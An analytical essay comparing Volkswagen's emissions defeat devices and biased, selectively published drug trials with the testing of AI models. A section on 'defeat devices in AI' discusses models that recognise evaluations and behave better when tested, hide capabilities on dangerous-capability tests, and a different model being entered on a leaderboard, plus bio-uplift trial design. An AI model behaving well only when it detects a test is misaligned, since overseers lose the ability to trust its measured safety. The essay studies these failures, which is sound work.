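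The ICCT had seen reports of European diesels that passed their tests but emitted far more on the road, and it asked West Virginia University to examine diesels sold in America. The job paid about $69,000, according to the university's engine laboratory (CAFEE, 2019). For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on five routes in California, through cities, along motorways and up a mountain. They also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 km, mostly on motorways between California and Washington State.

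On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted NOx, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. A BMW X5 met the limit except on the hilly route, where it emitted about ten times the permitted amount. Both Volkswagens passed on the rollers at California's official laboratory, emitting about half the permitted NOx or less. The researchers did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against generalising from three cars. But the difference between road and laboratory was far too large for hills or traffic to explain, and the BMW's results suggest that a carmaker could meet the American limit in most driving.

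The California Air Resources Board (CARB) spent over a year asking Volkswagen for an explanation, posing increasingly specific questions and running further tests of its own. Volkswagen's staff blamed driving patterns and technical faults and offered repairs that left the device in place. They disclosed the device only after regulators threatened to withhold the certification Volkswagen needed to sell its 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 an employee ignored instructions and told CARB that the cars treated their exhaust differently on test rollers. A supervisor formally admitted the device on 3 September.

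The EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* covers about 482,000 cars that emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. The total later rose to about 590,000 after investigators found devices in larger engines. Meanwhile, about 40 employees at Volkswagen and Audi had deleted thousands of documents.

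### Fines and the odds of getting caught

The EPA had already accused Volkswagen in 1973 of fitting about 25,000 cars with switches that turned off emission controls at certain temperatures. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines settled a case that closely resembles the later Volkswagen scandal. According to the EPA, 1.3 million engines passed the official test and then turned off their emission controls on the highway, emitting up to three times the permitted NOx. *Volkswagen isn't the first auto company accused of rigging tests* (Biesecker, 2015) also describes settlements with General Motors, Ford and Honda.

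| Case | Vehicles or engines | Penalty | Penalty per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen, 1973 | about 25,000 | $120,000 | about $5 |
| Truck-engine makers, 1998 | 1.3 million | $83.4 million | about $64 |
| Volkswagen, 2017 | about 590,000 | $4.3 billion | about $7,300 |

A firm gains from cheating if the saving on each vehicle exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A carmaker that saved $360 on a NOx trap and expected a penalty of $64 would profit even if it were sure to be caught. Companies also have to pay for repairs. EPA's *Mack Trucks Diesel Engine Settlement* puts total spending under the 1998 agreement at more than $1 billion, or about $800 an engine. That expense might deter a firm that expected to be caught, but Volkswagen's managers had good reason to think they would not be.

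The Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* also lists earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion, which bring the American total to about $34,000 a car. At that price, a 3% chance of detection would outweigh a saving of $800 a car. Large penalties were available before the scandal broke, since by 2015 the law allowed fines of up to $37,500 a car. But a heavy fine also gives a firm that has already sold half a million illegal cars a strong reason to keep quiet. In April 2014 staff briefed a supervisor on what Volkswagen might have to pay if regulators found the device, and the company kept hiding it for another 16 months.

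### Testing on the road

The European Union changed the test. Since September 2017, new types of car have had to pass a Real Driving Emissions (RDE) test, in which a driver takes the car onto public roads with portable instruments attached. The laboratory limit for a diesel's NOx is 80 mg/km. The road test at first allowed 2.1 times that limit, or 168 mg/km, and from 2020 allowed 1.43 times, or 114 mg/km. The first margin gave carmakers time to adapt, and the second was meant to cover measurement error in the portable instruments. A later revision reduced the factor to 1.1, which makes the road limit 88 mg/km.

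A road test varies with traffic, weather and the driver, so a carmaker cannot store its exact course in advance. Unlike the new laboratory cycle for CO2, it required carmakers to meet an emissions limit on the road itself. Roadside measurements by TRUE, a project of the ICCT and the FIA Foundation, have since found much lower NOx from diesels approved under the new rules than from the previous generation.

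Bernard and colleagues nevertheless found many ways in which a car could recognise a road test. The rules prescribe town driving first, then country roads, then motorway. The test equipment hangs from the tow bar or sits in an open boot, and it changes the pressure in the exhaust. A navigation system could recognise a route that testers often use. A carmaker could also make full use of the tolerance, or let the car pollute heavily for the first 20 minutes and make up for it later, although many real trips end within 20 minutes.

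To catch defeat devices, they propose changing one condition at a time, both on the road and in the laboratory, until emissions jump without a good engineering reason. They tried this on two Mercedes C-Class diesels approved before the road test existed. One passed the old laboratory test with emissions 15% below the limit. The same car emitted between 2.6 and 7.3 times that limit on four drives of a road route that complied with the new rules. The pattern suggested several devices that responded to air temperature, engine temperature and perhaps a timer. Road tests can only raise suspicion, however, and only an authority can make the carmaker explain the results.

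American regulators made their testing less predictable. A week after the notice of violation, the EPA told carmakers that it might add tests of its own to look for defeat devices, and it has kept the details secret. The 2017 settlement also required Volkswagen to test its cars with portable instruments like those that had exposed its cheating.

The United States already required carmakers to list and justify every auxiliary emission control device, meaning any feature that senses something such as speed or temperature and adjusts the emission controls in response. Volkswagen did not list the defeat device, and Audi later admitted that its larger engines contained at least three undisclosed features. The rule did not prevent the fraud, but it made the omission a false statement, which helped prosecutors afterwards. The EU introduced similar disclosure rules in 2016, and its approval authorities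 have had access to vehicle software since September 2020.

US and EU law both let carmakers reduce emission controls to protect the engine, but the EPA had spent years defining when this was acceptable, and it rejected excuses that depended on cheap parts. European officials had little guidance or expertise and usually accepted what carmakers told them. Bernard and colleagues concluded that most, if not all, diesel makers in the EU had used some kind of defeat device. The EU's Court of Justice has since narrowed the exception. It ruled in 2020 that preventing wear or clogging did not justify reducing controls, and in 2022 that controls which weaken outside a band of mild temperatures are unlawful if this happens for most of the year.

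### The courts in 2026

Volkswagen has paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, mostly in the United States, according to the Norwegian news report *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak* (Digi.no). In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud and sent two to prison. In January 2026 the US Department of Justice announced that it would stop bringing criminal charges for tampering with vehicles' emission diagnostics. Civil penalties remain, and the change mainly helps people who modify cars after sale.

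Other carmakers have done much better in Britain. About 1.6 million people have joined 13 group actions, and the High Court examined 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan, all of which denied cheating. In July 2026 the judge rejected most of the main allegations but found some breaches (Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions*, 2026). In October the court refused the claimants permission to appeal (Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026). The carmakers want more than £120 million in interim costs (Law360's *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win*), and Mercedes argues that buyers lost nothing and it owes them nothing (Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*).

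Volkswagen's software contained the official test cycles, which is almost impossible to explain innocently. An emissions control that weakens in cold weather is harder to judge, because cold can damage an engine. Courts have to decide whether the engineers had a good reason for this design, and the carmaker holds the best evidence.

### Defeat devices in AI

Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, applies the term to AI models. On this definition, a model has a defeat device if it meets three conditions:

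1. **A detector.** Some measurable feature of the input is more common in tests than in use, or less common.
2. **A concealed switch.** The model behaves differently when that feature is present, and neither the model nor its developer declares this.
3. **A favourable gap.** The model does better on the test's stated criterion in tests than in use.

If a model refused 99% of dangerous requests in tests but 90% of the same requests from customers, the gap would be nine percentage points. A filter that refuses suspicious requests is not a defeat device if nobody has concealed it. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a low score is favourable, so a model that hides its ability also counts as a defeat device. A model can meet the definition even if nobody intended the result.

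Ferrara's opening example is Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025. Meta had entered a version labelled "experimental" on LMArena, a website that ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers, and it briefly came second. Meta released a different model to the public, which ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena replied that Meta had not interpreted the site's policy as LMArena expected. It also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and tightened its rules.

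The gap is clear, but the rest of the definition fits poorly. Neither model detected anything. Meta simply sent one product to the test and gave another to the public, as if a carmaker had delivered a specially built car to the laboratory. The label "experimental" was also a partial disclosure, though few readers of a league table would have understood it. The remedy is simpler than for Volkswagen: the tester checks that the model it ranked is the one on sale. (Meta's private testing of other variants before the launch raises a separate problem, selective publication.)

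Evaluation awareness is much closer to Volkswagen's detector. In 2025 Needham and colleagues asked leading models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that if it saw one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human baseline was 0.92. Later that year Anthropic reported that in about 13% of the transcripts from its automated audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected it was being tested.

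The 43% in Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is based on the model's internal state rather than what it wrote, so it is not directly comparable. It is also stronger evidence, because it counts only transcripts in which the suspicion apparently affected a choice. This evidence supports Ferrara's first condition and much of the second. The third will remain unresolved until Anthropic publishes a proper estimate of the effect.

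If the model behaves perfectly in the 43% of transcripts where it suspects a test, but would otherwise misbehave in them as often as it does in the rest, its true rate of misbehaviour is about 1.75 times the measured one. That error is small compared with Volkswagen's factor of 35, but it could be much larger if the model recognises the most serious scenarios most easily. The test could also overstate misbehaviour, since a model that takes a scene for fiction may do things it would not do to a real person. Such a model could still be dangerous in use if it mistook a real situation for a test.

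Developers can measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by interfering with that recognition. Anthropic suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in some cases the model then misbehaved somewhat more. The experiment resembles turning a car's steering wheel while it is on the rollers to stop its software from recognising the test. It is less conclusive, because the intervention may disturb other parts of the model's behaviour.

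### A switch that nobody installed

At Volkswagen, engineers designed the defeat device, supervisors approved it and employees lied about it. Ferrara argues that similar devices have already emerged in leading AI models through training alone. Training rewards good behaviour in situations that often resemble tests, and a model may learn to behave well in those situations without learning to behave well everywhere. If so, a developer may sell a model with a defeat device without having built one or knowing it is there.

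This makes fraud the wrong charge in most cases, though it does not clear the developer, who chooses the training methods and decides how hard to look for side effects. A developer would be more clearly at fault if it trained a model to stop mentioning tests and then reported the change as progress, since the model might still recognise them. Ferrara points to strict liability, which holds a company responsible for the result regardless of intent. That would encourage developers to look for gaps only if outsiders could also find them, because otherwise developers would have a reason not to look.

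Disclosure rules for AI would also need a different form. The American rule required carmakers to list features that their engineers had put in, but an AI developer cannot list test-dependent behaviour that it has not found. A rule for AI could instead require developers to search for such behaviour and report which tests they ran for evaluation awareness, how often the model recognised that it was being tested, and how much its behaviour changed when researchers suppressed that recognition.

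The firmware study has no close equivalent for AI models either. Contag and colleagues knew which test cycles to look for, and found them as tables of numbers in readable code. Researchers can read an AI model's internal state only roughly. Ferrara therefore proposes varying one possible trigger at a time, such as the format of a question or signs that someone is watching, and looking for a sudden change in behaviour. Bernard and colleagues used a similar method on the Mercedes diesels.

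The road test is harder to copy for AI models. A car emits NOx on every kilometre, so a few days of driving exposed Volkswagen. An AI model's most dangerous behaviour may be so rare that ordinary use seldom reveals it, and testers can't responsibly wait for a real attack to see whether the model helps. They have to stage those situations, and the model may recognise that they are staged.

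## Choosing the comparison and the outcome: sponsor-designed drug trials

The company that pays for a clinical trial, called the sponsor, usually designs it too. It picks the comparator, which is the treatment its drug has to match or beat, and the endpoint, which is the main outcome the trial measures. A drug cannot detect that it is in a trial, so the sponsor has no use for a defeat device. It can get a good result more easily by choosing a comparator and endpoint that favor its drug. It can then follow its own plan exactly, report every number correctly and still mislead doctors.

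### Designing a trial to win

The simplest method is to give the comparator drug at the wrong dose. Most drugs work well within a range of doses. Below it they do too little, and above it they cause more side effects without doing more good. A sponsor can therefore make its own drug look more effective by giving the rival at too low a dose, or gentler by giving the rival at too high a dose.

A sponsor can influence a trial's result as much through the choice of endpoint as through the choice of comparison. Trials often use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as blood pressure or tumour growth that stands in for health or survival because it changes sooner. This can save years of waiting, but a drug can improve a poorly chosen surrogate while harming patients. In the 1980s doctors gave encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because the drugs suppressed the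 irregular heartbeats that often come before sudden death. In 1989 a trial funded by the US government found that patients on these drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

Sponsors also decide whom to enrol and for how long. Young patients with no other illness suffer fewer side effects than the people who will later take the drug, and a short trial misses harms that build up slowly. A short trial can also exaggerate a drug's benefits. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, researchers claimed in a journal article that the painkiller celecoxib caused fewer ulcers than its rivals after six months. They already had the data for the full 12 months, in which the advantage had disappeared.

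### How much worse is "no worse"?

Many trials are designed to show only that a new drug is no worse than an old one. This is sensible if the new drug is cheaper or safer. No trial can prove that two drugs are exactly equal, so the sponsor has to set a margin, the largest shortfall that still counts as "no worse".

Suppose an infection clears up in 50% of patients without treatment and in 70% of those who take the old drug. In a trial with 400 patients in each group, the new drug cures 65% and the old one 70%. The measured shortfall is 5 percentage points, but the true shortfall could be as large as 11.5 points (the upper end of the 95% confidence interval). The new drug fails if the margin, the largest shortfall the trial accepts, is 10 points, but passes if it is 12. The company can then call the new drug "non-inferior", even though it may provide less than half of the old drug's 20-point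 benefit.

A second company can then use the new drug as the comparator in its own trial. After four steps, each lowering the cure rate by 5 points, the rate would be back at 50%, the same as with no treatment, even though every drug had passed the test.

Sponsor-designed drug trials usually produce results that favour the sponsor. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* (Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues, 2015) examined 319 trials published in 2011 that compared active treatments and had at least 100 participants. Companies funded 182 of them, and those trials enrolled 82% of all participants. The new treatment got a favourable result in 82% of the company-funded trials and 63% of the others. Of the 57 company-funded trials that aimed to show a treatment was equivalent to another or no worse, 55 succeeded.

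Much of that success comes from the design, whoever funds the trial. Soonawala, Dekkers and colleagues (2016), in *Noninferiority is (too) common in noninferiority trials*, re-examined 175 such comparisons they had collected, published between 1993 and 2009. They found favourable results in 83%, with no important difference between industry and other funders. So the 55 out of 57 is weak evidence that companies rig their margins, and better evidence that the design seldom produces unfavourable results. Companies also choose this design more often than other funders do.

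### Every company's drug wins

A clear sign that sponsors influence results comes from trials of schizophrenia drugs. By the early 2000s, several companies that sold newer antipsychotics were funding trials against one another's products. Heres, Davis and colleagues collected these trials for *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006) and replaced the drugs' names in the abstracts with "Drug A" and "Drug B". Two doctors who did not know who had funded the trials then judged which drug each abstract favoured. They found that 27 of 30 abstracts favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer had funded them.

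Heres and colleagues then read the full reports for possible causes, and dosing was a prominent one. Studies from the mid-1990s had suggested that risperidone works best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses bring more movement disorders without more benefit. Its manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in some of its trials, while several trials by competitors allowed up to 12 mg. Trials by olanzapine's competitors often capped its dose at 15 mg, although 20 mg was the most effective dose. Some trials also had to raise the dose of one drug slowly while the other started at full strength, which matters a lot in a study that lasts only a few weeks.

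Risperidone was at a further disadvantage because it had been on sale for more than five years before some competing drugs were introduced. Patients who had already tried it without success could enter a trial comparing it with a newer drug, and the reports seldom stated whether the sponsor had excluded them. In two trials, ziprasidone counted as equivalent to its comparator if it kept just over 60% of the comparator's effect. If another drug were then tested against ziprasidone by the same standard, it could count as equivalent with about 36% of the original comparator's effect.

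Heres and colleagues admit that none of this proves the doses or margins caused the results. Only repeating each trial without the flaw could prove that. They also thought most of the flaws were subtle and probably not deliberate. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found real differences between the drugs, with olanzapine ahead of four rivals and risperidone ahead of two. These rankings held up fairly well after the analysts allowed for sponsorship. This suggests that the problem lay partly in the writing, and that the measurements may have been less slanted than the abstracts. Many doctors, however, only have time to read the abstract.

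### The average effect of sponsorship

Antipsychotics could be an unusually bad case. A broader review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 papers that had compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, published the review, and the 2017 version is still current.

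| Industry-sponsored studies compared with others | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 60% of independent studies favoured a product, about 76% of industry-sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the evidence for that figure as moderate and the evidence on conclusions as low. The figure for harms, the outcome that matters most for a comparison with AI safety, is based on four papers, and the true effect could be large in either direction.

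*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* has newer figures, though for a narrower group of studies. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that industry had funded alone and in 80% of those it had funded with others. Highly cited trials are more likely than others to have favourable results, so both figures are probably higher than the average for all trials.

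Drug companies can fairly answer that their trials are well run. The Cochrane reviewers checked standard signs of quality, such as whether patients were assigned to treatments at random and whether researchers kept track of them. Industry trials did as well as others on nearly all of these measures and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and staff from knowing who is taking which treatment. Heres and colleagues also praised the industry's record-keeping and noted that the independent antipsychotic trials they collected had between 9 and 113 patients per group, often too few to detect a difference.

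But these checks cover how researchers carried out a trial, so a trial can pass them all even if it gives the comparator drug at the wrong dose. The Cochrane reviewers conclude that industry sponsorship produces a bias that the standard checklists do not explain. In Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), their senior author, Lisa Bero, lists the ways a sponsor can create this bias, starting with how the sponsor frames the question.

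Companies can also reasonably answer that they pay for large trials of drugs they already expect to work, usually after running several smaller trials and dropping the failures. Flacco and colleagues accept this as one possible reason for the industry's success, alongside more rigorous trials, favourable designs and unpublished failures, and say that nobody can yet tell how much each contributes. Some of the 27% excess is therefore probably not due to bias. But this explanation fails for the antipsychotics. If one company funds a trial because it expects olanzapine to beat risperidone, and another because it expects the reverse, one of the trials should go against its sponsor.

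### Vioxx and the missing month

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib, under the name Vioxx, in 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause bleeding ulcers, and Merck ran the VIGOR trial hoping to show that rofecoxib was easier on the stomach. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* describes the trial, in which 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either 50 mg of rofecoxib a day or 500 mg of naproxen twice a day. Serious stomach and bowel problems were about half as common with rofecoxib.

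The design was in some respects unfavourable to Merck's own drug, rofecoxib. The dose was twice the maximum recommended for long-term use, which made any harm to the stomach more likely to appear. But the trial had no placebo group, so when patients on rofecoxib had more heart attacks than those on naproxen, researchers could not tell from the trial whether rofecoxib had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them. The published article favoured the second explanation and reported the result as a lower risk with naproxen.

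Merck had a respectable reason for leaving out a placebo, since people with rheumatoid arthritis need pain relief. Its explanation that naproxen had prevented heart attacks was also possible, because naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot. But there were five times as many heart attacks with rofecoxib as with naproxen, so naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to account for the whole difference. Aspirin prevents perhaps a quarter to a third. With so few cases, the true ratio could have been as low as 1.7, in which case preventing 40% would have been enough. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* notes that regulators in Australia and elsewhere were prepared to accept Merck's explanation.

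The article did not report the ratio of five, because it left out three heart attacks. VIGOR's cutoff for counting heart problems was earlier than its cutoff for stomach problems. Between the two cutoffs, three patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks and no patient on naproxen did. In *Expression of Concern*, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005) worked out the difference. They were editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial.

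| Heart attacks in VIGOR | Rofecoxib | Naproxen | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, without the three | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39–17.37) |
| All patients, with the three | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68–20.13) |
| Patients with no medical need for aspirin, without the three | 9 | 4 | 2.25 (0.63–10.02) |
| Patients with no medical need for aspirin, with the three | 12 | 4 | 3.00 (0.91–12.78) |

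Thomas Schnitzer, one of the trial's investigators, defended the article in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006). He said that an independent safety board had picked the cut-off date for heart problems, that researchers should not change such rules afterwards, and that a fourfold and a fivefold risk are essentially the same. Merck similarly said, in a statement reported by the Canadian medical journal CMAJ, that the three heart attacks came after a date fixed in advance.

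Schnitzer is right about the first two rows of the table, but omitting the three patients mattered more in the lower two. The article had suggested that the extra heart attacks were confined to a small group of patients whose medical history meant they should have been taking aspirin, which the trial did not allow. Doctors could then assume that everyone else was safe. All three omitted patients were outside that small group, and adding them raised the ratio for the remaining patients from 2.25 to 3. The evidence for these patients was still not conclusive, but it no longer gave doctors reason to assume they were safe.

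A date fixed in advance is not much of a defence either if it favours the sponsor. Schnitzer put the gap between the two dates at about two weeks. The editors' figures suggest a month or more, since the later date added nearly 400 patient-years among about 4,000 patients on rofecoxib. During that time, the problems that Merck's drug was supposed to prevent still counted in the trial's results, but the ones it might cause did not. By Schnitzer's account, the board chose the date while the trial was under way.

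According to Curfman and colleagues, a memorandum shows that at least two of the article's authors knew of the three heart attacks four and a half months before publication. This looks less like favourable design and more like concealment, though Schnitzer says the investigators outside Merck learned of the heart attacks only later. The editors also found that someone had deleted data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before Merck's team submitted it. Schnitzer says the deleted table was empty.

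A slide titled *VIGOR Serious CV thrombotic events Three Different Endpoints* gives the number of patients with serious clotting problems, such as heart attacks and strokes, under three definitions. The doctors running the trial reported 64 with rofecoxib and 32 with naproxen, expert reviewers confirmed 45 and 19, and a narrower standard definition gave 35 and 18. The risk was roughly twice as high with rofecoxib under each definition. Changing the endpoint would therefore not have made the drug look safe, and only the choice of comparator left room for an explanation in which rofecoxib was not harmful.

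A comparison with a placebo settled the question. Merck was also testing whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel, in people who did not need a painkiller and could safely take a placebo. *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* reports 1.5 clotting problems per 100 patient-years with Vioxx and 0.78 with the placebo. The difference became significant only after 18 months, so a one-year trial would probably have missed it. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004.

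### What regulators and public funders have tried

Regulators can settle the design before a trial starts. Under special protocol assessment, a sponsor sends its plan to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which aims to respond within 45 days on the endpoint, the size of the trial and the analysis. Once the two sides agree, neither can easily back out. The FDA also sets some margins itself. The manufacturer of an obesity drug that combines naltrexone and bupropion, for example, had to rule out a doubling of serious heart problems before approval and a 40% increase afterwards.

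That trial shows the limits of advance agreement. A quarter of the way through, serious heart problems were 41% less common with the drug than with the placebo, and the manufacturer publicly released this early result, which should have stayed secret. By the halfway point the reduction had shrunk to 12%, which could easily be chance. The trial then ended early, and nobody could say whether the drug met the stricter margin.

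American regulators also reanalyse the individual patient records that sponsors send to the FDA. In 2023 they did this for sotorasib, a lung cancer drug from Amgen. In the company's trial, tumours took about five weeks longer to start growing again than with chemotherapy, but patients did not live longer. The FDA's reviewers pointed to biases in how the trial had been run, and its outside advisers agreed that the result was unreliable. The agency refused full approval and asked for another trial.

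For Vioxx, this safeguard partly worked. The FDA published the updated VIGOR data in February 2001, which is how the journal's editors first learned of the three missing heart attacks. But the warning on the drug's label did not change until April 2002, 22 months after Merck sent the agency its findings. Re-analysis also depends on what a company hands over. In a safety report on trials of Vioxx in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems, Merck largely left out deaths among patients who had stopped taking the drug, which made the extra deaths look less serious.

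Neither safeguard forces a company to test its drug against the best alternative. A placebo is often a good comparator for a regulator deciding whether a drug works and is safe enough, but doctors want to know which drug to prescribe. Lathyris, Patsopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials*, looked at 577 trials involving the 15 companies with the most registered trials and found that 67% of the trials tested only one company's products. Flacco and colleagues found only three trials out of 319 in which two companies jointly paid to test their products against each other.

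Public money can fund comparisons that makers of newer drugs have little reason to pay for. According to Patient Care Online, the US National Institutes of Health funded CATIE, a trial that compared four newer antipsychotics with perphenazine, a cheap drug from the 1950s. Its endpoint was the time until a patient stopped taking the drug for any reason, which reflects both poor results and unpleasant side effects. Perphenazine was not significantly worse than any of the four.

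CATIE cost more than $40 million, but people still argued about its design. MDedge's *CATIE's surprises* reports complaints that olanzapine did best because patients got a relatively high dose of it, while the average dose of ziprasidone was 30% below an equivalent level. Public funding removes the motive to choose a dose that favors a sponsor's drug, but someone still has to choose the dose. Heres and colleagues suggested a cheaper approach, which was to ask the rival manufacturer what dose of its drug the trial should use.

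### Does a model help a novice?

AI developers have borrowed the design of drug trials to test whether a model helps people do something dangerous. In these uplift trials, one group works with the model and a control group works without it. A drug company usually hopes for a large difference between the groups, but a developer that wants to release its model with few restrictions hopes for a small one.

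Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial of this kind. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders gave the control group's plans an average score of 25%, compared with 42% for people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for people with Claude Opus 4, about 2.5 times the control group's score.

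Anthropic also set the thresholds. It used a simple risk model to estimate that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would be acceptable and that 5 times would add significant danger. Claude Opus 4's uplift was 2.5 times, which Anthropic considered too close to the lower threshold, so it released the model with stricter protections than any of its earlier models had, although the threshold did not strictly require them.

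Small changes in the design would have changed the finding. If the control group had scored 22%, the uplift would have been nearly 2.9 times, above the lower threshold, and in groups this small chance alone could easily have moved the score that far. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the comparator, the uplift from Claude Opus 4 would have been only 1.5 times. A developer that always compared its new model with the previous one could report a modest increase every time, like the chain of drugs that are each "no worse" than the last. The upper threshold could not have been reached, because a control score of 25% allows at most a fourfold improvement on a scale that ends at 100%.

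The endpoint was also a surrogate, since someone who can write a good plan may still be unable to build a weapon. Active Site, a research organisation, tested practical skills instead in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Over the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic code. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use AI models. The endpoint, registered in advance, was completing the whole sequence of tasks. Only 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) completed it, compared with 6.6% of the control group (about five).

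AI did not help on that endpoint, but it looked somewhat useful on others. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, and the AI group did better in four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They reported all of this, but a developer could quote only the first result and still be accurate.

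The range also matters for deciding what counts as a pass. These models passed if a trial only has to find no significant difference, but failed if it has to rule out a doubling, as the obesity drug's manufacturer had to do for heart problems. The first rule favors small trials, because they are less likely to find a significant difference even when there is one. Under the second rule, a developer that wanted to pass would need to pay for a large trial.

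Newer models have long since surpassed those used in both trials, and the open question for Anthropic is now whether its models meet CB-2, its threshold for replacing rare experts. Trials to test this need participants with advanced training, who are hard to recruit, so the groups will probably be small again.

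## Publishing some results and not others: trial registration

A drug company can design every trial fairly and still mislead doctors if it runs several and publishes only those with favorable results. An AI developer can do the same with test scores, and running a test costs much less than running a trial.

### The best of several results

Suppose each run of a test gives the true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of one point. A single result is right on average, but the better of two overstates the truth by about 0.56 points on average, because two results are typically 1.13 points apart and the better one exceeds their average by half that gap. The error grows with the number of results a firm can choose from. The table assumes that the results are independent and the noise follows a bell curve.

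| Results to choose from | Average overstatement by the best one, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 200 | 2.75 |

These errors can occur without anyone falsifying anything or planning to deceive. A researcher may write up the exciting trial first and never get round to the dull one. A bond issuer benefits from the same kind of selective reporting when it asks several agencies for a rating and uses only the highest.

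A company with only one trial can still publish selectively, because most trials measure many outcomes. If a drug does nothing, each outcome has about a 2.5% chance of giving a statistically significant result in the drug's favour. With 27 unrelated outcomes, the chance of at least one such result is about 50%.

### Antidepressants in the journals and in the FDA's files

To measure this kind of selection, researchers need a complete list of trials, including unpublished ones. The FDA has one for the drugs it approves. A company must tell the agency about every trial it intends to use in an application, state in advance how it will analyse the data, and then report the results of that analysis, good or bad. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the medical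 journals. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive against the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The published articles presented 48 of 51 trials (94%) as positive, whereas the FDA had judged 38 of 74 (51%) positive. The 11 articles that contradicted the FDA covered trials in which the drug had failed on the main outcome set in advance, and they highlighted a different result. Nine of them left out the failed outcome.

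Turner and colleagues also calculated an effect size for each drug, which is the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of the patients' scores. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, or 32% higher. At 0.31, the average patient on the drug does better than about 62% of patients on the placebo, and at 0.41, better than about 66%. The drugs worked, but less well than doctors had reason to think from the journals.

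In the FDA's data, the trials that reached the journals had an average effect of 0.37. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore accounts for roughly 0.06 of the inflation, and flattering write-ups of the published ones account for roughly 0.04.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back the missing trials or journals had rejected them. The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, so journals had no obvious reason to reject them for their size. It is harder to blame editors for the 11 articles with a main outcome that differed from the original plan, though editors could have asked to see that plan.

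### Study 329

One such switch is known in detail because of lawsuits. In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, ran Study 329, which tested its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) against an older drug and a placebo in 275 teenagers with depression. The trial's plan named two primary and six secondary outcomes, and paroxetine did not significantly beat the placebo on any of them.

Using company documents released in litigation, Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield (2008) found in *Clinical trials and drug promotion* that the company and the investigators went on to try at least 19 further outcomes. Paroxetine did significantly better on four of them. The 2001 article listed eight outcomes, four from the plan and the four new ones that favoured paroxetine.

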